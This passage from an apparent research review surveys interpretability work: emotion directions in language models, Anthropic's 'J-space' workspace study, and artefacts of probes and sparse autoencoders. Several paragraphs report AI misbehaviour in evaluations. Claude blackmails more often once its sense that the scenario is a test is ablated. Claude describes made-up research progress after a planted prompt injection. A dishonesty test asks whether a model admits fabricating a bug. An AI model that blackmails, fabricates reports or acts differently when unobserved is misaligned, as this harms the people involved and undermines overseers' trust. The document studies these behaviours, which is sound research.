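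Valence and arousal, the two dimensions psychologists use to describe emotions, don't fully explain these effects. Amplifying either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, although the two emotions have opposite valence. The model's concept of desperation evidently includes what desperate people tend to do, which valence and arousal don't capture.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" but don't claim that the model feels anything. They also found important differences from human emotion. The directions mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words rather than a lasting mood, and the model uses the same directions for itself, the user and fictional characters.

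In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think that even the term "functional emotions" is too strong. Fear narrows a person's attention and speeds up decisions, and Goldenberg and Gross see no comparable change in the model. They also point to brain-imaging research in which the same emotion produces different patterns in different people and situations. They argue that a consistent direction for fear looks more like knowledge of what the word means than like an emotion.

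That last argument is weaker than it looks, because averaging over 1,200 stories would produce a single direction for fear even if the model represented each instance differently. But their conclusion that the model represents emotion concepts is close to the interpretation Sofroniew and colleagues themselves recommend. Evidence that these concepts resemble human ones also goes beyond valence and arousal. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues report in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* that several families of models represent emotions in a way that fits appraisal theory, in which an emotion depends on how someone evaluates a situation.

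### Thought or writing?

As with grammatical categories, these comparisons are hard to interpret because the models learn from human writing. A human-like arrangement of concepts may reflect how people write about things rather than how they think about them. "Grief" and "sadness" appear in similar stories, so a model could learn to represent them similarly whether or not people's minds organise emotions by valence.

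The human data in these comparisons are often based on words too. Sofroniew and colleagues used valence and arousal ratings from people who were judging emotion terms. A correlation of 0.81 between those ratings and a model's activations could mean only that both reflect how English speakers use the terms. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a comment on the study from Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a model can teach us about those in brains.

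One reply is that this dependence on human writing is what makes the models useful for studying grounding. If a learner with no senses can work out from text which words people find pleasant, that information is in the text, though people may not get it from there. Xu, Peng and colleagues therefore describe language models as a "how-possibly" model of human cognition. They add that learning this way is very inefficient, since GPT-3's training text would take a person about 20,000 years to read.

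The reply is more convincing when models succeed than when they fail. If a model gets something right, the information must have been in its training data, though for a commercial chatbot these include human feedback as well as text. The models may also have seen some of the answers, since both sets of word ratings are public, but that wouldn't explain why they did worse on senses and actions. A better learner might still find information that one model missed. The gap between GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 is a reason not to treat any one model's limits as the limits of what can be learned from language.

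The evidence rules out an extreme version of the grounding view, that a learner without a body could acquire nothing resembling the structure of human concepts. Such a learner can acquire everyday categories, many similarity relations and the emotional tone of words. It's much less clear whether sensory experience is necessary for the rest. The weak results for senses and actions support the idea that it is, but they come mostly from older models, and Chlapanis and colleagues found that direct ratings improve with scale. Their free-description results are harder to explain on the language-only view, because the gap in those results persists in much newer models.

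All of these studies compared models with human data that already existed, so none of their findings is a tested prediction yet. Blind people would be natural participants for a new experiment. If their knowledge of colour comes mainly from language, they should tend to differ from sighted people on the same colour judgements that text-only models get wrong.

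## Do language models contain a counterpart of the brain's global workspace?

The studies described so far looked for particular categories and concepts in language models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for a way of organising concepts that neuroscientists had proposed to explain human consciousness. They mainly studied Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and concluded that it keeps a small set of concepts available for speech and reasoning, while most of its processing happens outside that set.

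### A theory of what people can report

People can say whose face they are looking at, but not how their visual system recognised it. Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, explains this difference by where information goes in the brain. The brain has many specialised processors, such as those for vision, movement and language, which work in parallel and mostly in isolation. A little information at a time enters a shared workspace, where every processor can use it. People can talk about that information, hold it in mind and reason with it, while the rest stays unconscious.

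Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed that neurons with long connections, most common in areas such as the prefrontal cortex, form this workspace. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe two of its signatures. One is ignition, in which brain activity suddenly spreads and sustains itself about a quarter of a second after someone sees a strong enough stimulus. Activity from a weaker stimulus dies away. The other is limited capacity, which is why people absorbed in one task can fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

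Global workspace theory concerns what philosophers call access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience, which is a separate concept.

Researchers could not assume that a language model would contain a workspace. Engineers don't build transformers with separate processors for separate tasks, and information passes through the layers once for each word, without the loops that sustain activity in the brain.

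### From an activation to a list of words

Gurnee and colleagues started with one property of the human workspace, that people can report what is in it. They looked for concepts that a model was in a position to express in its output, whether or not it did. They then tested whether these concepts had the workspace's other properties.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how an activation in a middle layer affects the words the model might produce. A Jacobian is a grid of numbers that records how much a tiny change to each number in one list would change each number in another. Here it relates the middle-layer activation to the final-layer activations at the same position and all later ones, which the model uses to compute its word probabilities.

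The effect varies with the context, so the researchers averaged the Jacobians over 1,000 extracts of 128 word-pieces each. Suppose a small change in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 3, 1 and 2 in three contexts. The average is 2, so this direction generally makes the model more likely to output "spider". A change in another direction might raise the score by 6 in the first context but lower it by 3 in each of the other two. The average is 0, so the increase specific to the first context does not appear in the averaged result.

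If h is an activation, J is the averaged grid for its layer, and W is the grid with which the model converts final activations into word scores, the lens computes

softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting these gives a ranked list of words for any activation.

For one question with the answer "red", the Jacobian lens's top word was "color" in the earlier middle layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens, an older method that leaves out J, produced meaningless fragments in the earlier layers. The tuned lens, which learns to predict the model's final output, gave "red" in almost every layer. Of the three, the Jacobian lens was the worst at predicting the next word but the best at finding the steps on the way to it.

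The lens has one direction for each word-piece in the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues define the "J-space" as the set of activations that can be made by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The limit is essential because there are more word directions than numbers in an activation, so a large enough mixture could reproduce almost any activation. With the limit, the J-space accounted for no more than 10% of the variation in activations.

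The lists make sense in only part of the network. In roughly the first third of the layers they are mostly noise, and in the last few they give the next word. The researchers treat the layers in between, from about 38% to 92% of the way through, as the possible workspace.

### A small part with a large effect

To test whether the J-space controls what a model reports, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. They then swapped the activation's values along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, without changing anything else, and the model answered "Rugby".

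Other experiments used questions with an unspoken intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Replacing the concept "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, replacing the intermediate concept produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

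Any direction that represents spiders might have worked equally well, so the researchers also found directions for concepts without using the lens. They divided each one into the part inside the J-space and the remainder, which was much larger:

| What the researchers exchanged | New item among the model's top five when asked to name one | New answer to a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own word directions | 88% | 60% |
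| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in a typical concept's representation in the naming experiment and 10–15% in the other. The last row suggests that the rest of the representation acts mostly by changing the J-space in later layers.

Claude could also bring concepts into the J-space on request. The researchers told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. As it copied the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". When they told Claude to ignore a concept, the concept still appeared more often than when they hadn't mentioned it, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

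The evidence for flexible use is less consistent. A workspace should make one concept available to many operations, and replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But similar swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, as number words usually were. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

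### Reports change while fluent text continues

According to the theory, routine processing doesn't need the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by giving Claude passages in Spanish and exchanging the "Spanish" and "French" directions while it processed the question that came with each passage:

| Task | Normal answer | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
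| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in every kind of task, but only some of the answers depended on it. The exchange did not change the activations for the passage itself, so the model could still continue in Spanish using information from them. Naming the language evidently relied on the J-space.

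A related experiment used line length, which a model must track to put line breaks in the right places. No numbers appeared in the J-space when Claude simply continued a passage, but they did when the researchers asked for the length. Exchanging numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties then changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same exchange didn't affect the line breaks, but this adds little evidence, because the J-space contained no numbers to exchange while Claude was continuing the passage.

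The researchers then ablated the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active word directions at each position across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was likely to say next, so that the ablation would affect reasoning more than speech. Scores hardly changed on answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment, judging whether sentences were grammatical, or finding answers in a text. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The ablated Sonnet 4.5 also fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5 on analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, which presumably replaced some of what it would have held in the J-space.

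Removing the J-space doesn't separate Claude's simple abilities from its higher-order ones as neatly as Anthropic's plain-language summary suggests. Anthropic writes there that without the J-space Claude "still interacted normally, but lost its higher-order cognitive functions", and counts recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need it. Yet scores on TriviaQA, a factual quiz, also fell sharply. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They also suggest that "automatic" processing in a model could be defined as processing that doesn't need the J-space. That would make it true by definition that automatic tasks don't use the J-space, so the theory needs another way to identify automatic tasks in advance.

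One test borrowed from psychology avoids this problem because it uses the same material for both tasks. Psychologists ask people either to say a word that comes to mind or to avoid it, and avoiding it takes deliberate control. Dehaene and Naccache report that the Anthropic team gave Claude a passage that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower but not France, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. Ablating the "France" direction in the later workspace layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Ablating it in the early workspace layers barely affected naming, but made the model fail to avoid "France" about five times as often. The model apparently needs the early representation to avoid the obvious answer but not to give it.

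### Assessments that the model didn't voice

The lens sometimes showed judgements that were missing from the model's output. In one test, an automated auditor let Claude Opus 4.5 search for anything it liked, and the model chose recent interpretability research. The auditor returned fabricated results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Claude ignored them and described research progress that it had made up. While it was processing the fabricated results, the lens's top words included "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". Gurnee and colleagues infer that it had identified the results as a prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate a model.

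They also used a blackmail scenario like the one in the study of emotion directions. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared early on, so they ablated 28 directions associated with tests and fiction. The share of responses in which Claude explicitly called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, suggests a simpler explanation in another of the invited commentaries. The ablation may have stopped the model from writing words like "test", and what a model writes affects what it does next. He still expects some real effect, and considers the prompt-injection case impressive because he wouldn't have thought of the explanation in that case himself.

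### How much of the theory the model matches

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery "a landmark in consciousness research" because it provides a version of their theory that researchers can test mechanically. As two of the theory's creators, they have an interest in its success, but they also list several gaps. Their questions led the Anthropic team to run further experiments.

Gurnee and colleagues noted in their first draft that nobody had shown ignition in the model. They then blended the input representations of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit…" and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers, the activation shifted smoothly from one country to the other. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country as the proportions changed, then switched abruptly to the other. This resembles an all-or-nothing choice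 between interpretations, though they aren't sure that it matches the competition for entry into the workspace seen in the brain.

Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 active word directions was a lot, since human working memory is typically estimated at three or four items. The team therefore gave Claude long lists of words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at any point across all the workspace layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole list of 80 appeared after the model had read only the first few. The 25 directions may therefore amount to one or two ideas. But the lens misses any concept without a single-word name, so it could also underestimate the capacity.

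The lack of recurrence is harder to resolve. Activity in the brain's workspace can sustain itself and continues when a person is resting, whereas a transformer only responds to input. Dehaene and Naccache accept that successive layers can partly substitute for repeated cycles, as can feeding the model's own words back to it as input. They add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, and that the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model, while their theory predicts specialised neurons.

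Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, distinguish three claims that can be conflated under the term "global workspace". The weakest is that some of a model's representations are available for report and reasoning, and they consider the evidence for this strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control which representations enter it and what effects they have. The strongest is that this stream connects specialised modules and broadcasts to all of them, as global workspace theory says the human workspace does.

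For the middle claim, Gurnee and colleagues have some signs of a shared mechanism. The network's layers amplified word directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and some attention heads were especially good at copying them between positions. In another experiment, they added a concept's direction to the activations for a user's message and asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought. Switching off those attention heads reduced how often it named the concept from 54% to 9%. Butlin and colleagues find this evidence suggestive but inconclusive. The lens selects directions that influence later words, so their influence is unsurprising, and each might have its effects by a different route. For the strongest claim, Gurnee and colleagues have no evidence of separate modules.

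Even a model with a complete workspace might not have experiences. Some philosophers and scientists, Naccache among them, think that access is all there is to consciousness. Others think that experience also requires living cells, a body or something else that models lack. Butlin and colleagues are very uncertain, but they think the results should modestly raise our estimate of the chance that models have experiences. Ablating the J-space made Claude describe its own experience in more mechanical language, but it did the same to Claude's descriptions of other people's experiences. We can therefore learn from this result how the model writes about experience, but not whether it has any.

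### Attempts to replicate the results

Nanda is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives partial access to it, but he offers no strong opinion on the comparison with the brain. He had already expected something similar for engineering reasons that don't depend on a theory of consciousness. A model that answers multi-step questions has to store the intermediate results somewhere, and if many parts of the network use a concept, it is efficient for them all to use the same direction for it.

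He and two junior researchers tested the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 text extracts instead of 1,000. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the results were mixed:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Intermediate steps in multilingual questions and typing errors | Replicated |
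| Intermediate steps in factual questions | Some effect, but exchanging the answer always worked better |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Not replicated |

The result for factual questions matters because the directions for "France" and "Paris" might be related. Exchanging "France" would then partly exchange "Paris" too, even if the model doesn't use one to work out the other. In Claude, exchanging the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than exchanging the answer, which counts against this explanation. Nanda suspects that his factual questions were too easy, and that the failures could be due to mistakes in the experiments or to a weaker model. His list doesn't include the Spanish-to-French exchange or the broad ablation, which provide the best evidence that the J-space serves only some kinds of task.

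Others have started to apply the lens to open models. *JLence* reimplements it for four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and *jspace lenses* supplies ready-made versions for five. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports a negative result, though on a much smaller model from 2019. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the workspace depends on a model's size, so the failure on GPT-2 doesn't contradict what they found in Claude, but it does limit how general their claim can be.

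Nanda's group also found something unexpected in Qwen, whose vocabulary has single word-pieces for some whole Chinese phrases, including "what does it mean". These phrases appeared in the lens after puns, crossword clues, lines of verse and other text whose context was unclear. When the group pushed the activations away from the directions for these phrases, Qwen became worse at recognising what kind of text it was reading. In response to "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", for example, it praised the nutritional value of eggs and missed the pun. Nanda calls the finding preliminary because the test used only six prompts and removing the directions had little effect. If it holds up, the lens can show which operation a model is carrying out as well as which concepts it is using.

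### Which way the learning ran

Researchers mostly used what they knew about people to study models, rather than the reverse. Gurnee and colleagues used global workspace theory to choose which properties to test, and Dehaene and Naccache suggested more tests based on research on human consciousness. One is based on experiments in which people learn that one event predicts another. When there is a gap between the two events, people seem to need awareness to learn the connection. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with other words in between. Early results suggest that ablating the J-space impairs Claude's prediction across longer gaps but not when the two words are adjacent.

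The theory also inspired a new training method. If a model reasons with concepts it is disposed to say, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work, then tested it without interruptions. In a test of whether it would admit to fabricating a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ablating 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. Nanda likes the method but thinks other theories could also have suggested it.

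Language models also give consciousness researchers a new way to experiment. Dehaene and Naccache write that exchanging one conscious content for another "remains a dream for neuroscientists", but researchers can make this kind of swap in a model thousands of times and check every consequence.

Cognitive scientists also gained evidence about how a workspace could arise. Earlier AI researchers had built workspaces into networks deliberately, but this one emerged in training and was present before Anthropic trained the model to act as an assistant. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a workspace may be a general solution for flexible reasoning, one that brains and models reach independently. Nanda's engineering argument that any network that computes in several steps would benefit from a shared format makes this more plausible. But the model isn't a fully independent case, because it learned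 from text by people who report their thoughts and explain their reasoning.

On this report's scale, the study counts mainly as recovery, because it found in a model a kind of organisation that theorists had already described in people. It also contributes to a dispute about whether the workspace's functions require recurrent loops. A transformer can apparently perform several of these functions within a single pass, which has no loops. This doesn't settle whether experience requires recurrence, as some theories hold.

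The experiments involved no human participants or brain recordings, but the results raise a question about the brain. The model stores reportable and unreportable information in the same units, in overlapping directions. Dehaene and Naccache want to use recordings of large numbers of prefrontal neurons to find out whether the brain does this too, though they think the brain more likely evolved dedicated cells.

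### Choosing what to say

The J-space consists of things a model might say, which raises the question of how people or models choose among them. If you passed a clown juggling iPhones, you would immediately have things to say about it, though no list of rules could have prepared you for that. Chomsky called this ability the creative aspect of language use. He thought science had made no progress on it since Descartes and perhaps never would.

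Sripada (2026), in *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind*, argues that language models have made it less mysterious how a physical system can respond appropriately to new situations. They demonstrate at least one way to do it, and researchers can inspect, damage and retrain them. Sripada concedes that explaining the ability in models wouldn't by itself explain it in people, but he thinks both probably rely on some of the same principles. He and Rick Lewis have written a longer defence of that view.

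Gurnee and colleagues inspected such a choice in a rhyme. After "The soldier marched into the night," Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens showed "fight" before Claude had written any of the second line. When the researchers replaced it with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the planned last word had also affected the word before it.

This explains how a planned word affects the rest of a line, but not why the model planned that word. Gurnee and colleagues haven't identified the mechanism that determines which concepts enter the J-space. Until someone does, the part of Chomsky's problem about why a speaker mentions the clown and not the weather remains unsolved, even for models.

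## How can a discovered concept be told from an artefact of the method?

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, matched a simple algorithm almost perfectly to language models whose internal connections were still random. These models had learned nothing from text, so the match was an artefact of the method. Probes and sparse autoencoders can produce artefacts too. Such artefacts matter to linguists because Futrell and Mahowald base their case that models represent hierarchical structure largely on probes and causal interventions.

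### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn the labels without relying much on the model. An activation usually contains enough information to identify the current word, so a probe could memorise that "walk" is a verb and score well without detecting anything about the word's role in the sentence (an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025).

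Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. The labels might look like this:

| Word | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| "walk" in "they walk home" | verb | adjective |
| "walk" in "a long walk" | noun | adjective |
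| "long" in "a long walk" | adjective | verb |
| "they" in "they walk home" | pronoun | noun |

No model could have learned from text that "walk" is always an adjective. To get the control labels right, a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Hewitt and Liang subtract the accuracy on the control task from the accuracy on the real task, and call the difference selectivity. They tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, with 45 possible labels:

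| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score about the same on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units could also memorise most of the random labels, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy on the real task. When a probe of this kind had to find the word that each word depends on, it got 92.3% of the real links right and 93.0% of the random ones.

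Measuring selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent grammar best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may be due to words being easier to identify there.

Hewitt and Manning used a different safeguard for their structural probe, comparing its performance on trained layers with its performance on a layer of random connections. The random layer also preserves information about which word is which, so memorising words can't easily explain why the probe did so much better on the trained layers.

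Control tasks can also mislead, because a probe's high score on one may be partly due to activations that already make words easy to identify. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe got 74.48% of the random labels right, although other tests in the study suggested that it was the least prone to learning a task by itself.

The control also has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes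 still did better than their controls.

### Interventions that are too flexible

An intervention seems to give safer evidence than a probe because it changes what the model does, but researchers must first decide how to translate between the model's activations and the variables in their proposed algorithm. Grammatical number, for example, might correspond to a position along one direction. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the translation can be any reversible function, however complicated.

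They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations at each layer, and that every possible output can be produced from some activation at each layer.

The proof works because a complicated enough function can carry out the algorithm itself. Each activation is unique to one input, so the function can identify the input and calculate any variable the algorithm needs. Researchers then replace that variable's value with its value from another input. The function can map the result back to an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer, so the intervention succeeds even if the network never calculated the variable.

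Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice, using texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm had a single internal variable, which recorded whether the giver was named first or second. If the model used this variable, replacing its value with one from a text with the opposite order should make the model name the other person.

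The experiments used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. When the translation was an eight-layer neural network, almost every intervention on the largest model gave the predicted answer at every stage of training, and even before training began. The method also worked in untrained versions of the smaller models, two of which never learn the task. With a linear translation, the match became nearly perfect only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and it improved roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

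Researchers looking for new concepts may therefore miss one that the model stores in a more complicated way if they allow only linear translations. But allowing any translation lets them find whatever they are looking for.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the proof. (Geiger helped develop the search for directions that the filler-gap study used.) They grant that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that can be matched to it in this way. But they don't think every such match is explanatory, because a good explanation should predict what the system will do in new situations.

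In their example, a child sees two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. One explanation is that the child judges each pair separately and then compares the two judgements. If so, a child who can tell up from down should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A child who fails with the arrows probably has a narrower ability than this explanation implies.

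Sutter and colleagues' own results support this standard. Their complicated translations worked on new texts that used familiar names, but failed when the names were new too. An algorithm based on the order of names shouldn't depend on which names they are. A held-out test is therefore useful only if it varies something that shouldn't matter under the proposed explanation. Kumon and Yanaka's test of filler-gap directions on new vocabulary did this, and the directions transferred poorly.

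Sutter's group used neural networks of several layers to learn the required translations. In an experiment on judging whether things are the same, the networks came close to a perfect match for two of the three algorithms and failed for the other. Geiger and colleagues' claim that the group couldn't learn the translations even with these networks is therefore too strong, and we can't rely on false matches being hard to find.

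Geiger and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had shown that a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. Linear methods are therefore a reasonable default, though the lack of known cases may partly reflect how rarely researchers look for them.

### Readable features from random networks

A sparse autoencoder doesn't use labels, so it can't learn a labelled task by mistake. Researchers often count one of its features as interpretable if a language model, given only a short description of the feature, can accurately predict which passages activate it.

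*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with random connection strengths. Features from the random copies were about as interpretable as those from the trained originals in the larger models, but less interpretable in the smallest ones.

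A further control helps explain why features from a random network can score above chance. When the researchers gave each word a new random input vector every time it occurred, the scores dropped to about chance. Normally, a random network gives similar activations to each occurrence of a word, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "Tuesday" and a labeller can describe it correctly, even though the feature reflects the text rather than anything the network has learned.

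Most features in random networks responded to one word-piece or a handful of them, whereas features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range, as features that represent abstract concepts should. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring this range as well as interpretability, and routinely comparing the results with those from random networks.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In the version that did best, each feature's direction started at random and had to stay close to where it started. The headline scores, on which 1 is perfect, were:

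| Test | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting from descriptions where features are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test is causal: it exchanges features inside the model and checks how the model's answers change. An edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that people there speak French. The test includes a search for the best set of features to exchange, and an autoencoder for one of the models had 73,728 to choose from. With so many available, even badly chosen features can be useful together.

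The requirement that a direction stay "close to where it started" was fairly loose, because its similarity to its random starting point only had to be at least 0.8. A direction of length 1 can meet that limit and still have a part of length 0.6 perpendicular to the starting point, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and training can point that part wherever it is most useful. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the score for rebuilding activations fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Learning good directions therefore helps, but less than the high scores of trained autoencoders would suggest.

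Nobody knows the correct list of features in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 features of their own, with about 20 active at a time and some much rarer than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in these activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. This is a particular problem for discovery, because a concept that experts have overlooked may well be rare.

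Korznikov and colleagues say their results count against the usual ways of evaluating autoencoders, not against autoencoders in general. If a new type of autoencoder clearly beat the random versions, that would be better evidence that it had found something in the model.

### Several explanations of the same behaviour

Even when a result depends on what a network has learned, more than one explanation may fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each. It had learned "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of the inputs A and B is 1, and otherwise gives 0. A network could calculate this in several ways, for example:

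- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

If A and B are both 1, the formula that starts with "A or B" calculates 1 for "A or B" and 1 for "A and B", then gives 0. The other formula calculates 0 for both of its parts and also gives 0. The two formulas always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for parts of the network that could do the whole task alone. They found 85, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as a series of logical steps. They then started from two algorithms and searched the network for their intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, and all of them passed the intervention test that researchers use to confirm such matches.

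Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. But networks that had to learn several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four operations. Language models are far larger and do far more things, so it isn't clear how serious the problem is for them. Méloux and colleagues think anyone who expects it to disappear at larger scales should show why.

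Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one. Researchers could also be required to justify leaving the rest of the network out of an explanation, or to test the explanation in several independent ways. Or they could accept any explanation that lets them predict and control the network. That may be enough for an engineer, but a psychologist who wants a hypothesis about people needs to know which intermediate steps to look for. If two explanations of a model suggest different steps, the psychologist should treat both as candidates and find an experiment for which they predict different results.

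### Familiar names for unfamiliar concepts

The methods discussed so far can make researchers see a concept that isn't there. Labelling can instead hide a real concept, because people tend to choose labels from the concepts they already know, and so do language models trained on human writing.

Suppose a feature responds to passages in which one person knows something that another is about to find out. Its examples involve surprise parties, medical results and the last chapters of detective novels. A labeller calls it "secrets". Researchers might test the label on 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't, as Korznikov and colleagues did. If 44 of the first set and 49 of the second are classified correctly using the label, its accuracy is 93%.

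The label is still wrong, because the feature does not activate on secrets that nobody is about to discover. Random passages rarely mention such secrets, so being too broad barely lowers the label's score on the test. The label misses a distinction that might have been new, and its high score gives researchers no reason to recheck it.

A better test would include passages that are about secrets but don't activate the feature. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) uses a benchmark with such near misses. For a concept about JSON, a data format, the benchmark includes code that handles similar data but never mentions JSON.

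An unfamiliar concept may also get no convincing label. Feldhus and Kopf report that GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons of one GPT-2 model, but only about 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 out of 1. A low score could mean that the neuron responds to several unrelated things, that the description is poor, or that people have no word for the pattern. Researchers who keep only the well-described neurons discard all three kinds of case. Feldhus and Kopf add that language models often give overly generic descriptions, and that the result can depend heavily on the prompt.

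The standards for judging discovery methods have the same bias. Balasubramanian and Feizi compared a sparse autoencoder with an agent that looks up similar activations in a database and inspects the text they came from. Both methods had to name the main concepts in legal summaries and encyclopedia passages. The agent covered up to 1.9 times as much of the content. Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that methods such as autoencoders don't yet provide insights beyond what a search of their training data could find.

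Balasubramanian and Feizi scored the answers against concepts that people had listed, or asked a language model to judge them. A concept that neither the people nor the judge recognised would have scored nothing, so this experiment could hardly have detected a new one. They themselves call for benchmarks that require more than retrieval.

No published experiment appears to have measured how often labelling hides an unfamiliar concept. A researcher could test this by inventing a category, training a small model on text that follows it, and checking whether the usual labelling process yields a description of the category or a familiar name. Researchers have proposed ways of naming unfamiliar concepts, but a new name is useful only if the concept behind it is real.

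### Five checks

Each check in the table below guards against at least one of these problems. The table shows how the checks apply to an example claim, that Pythia models complete the text about Juana and Kristi by tracking the order of the names. The evidence is Sutter and colleagues' experiment with the complicated translation.

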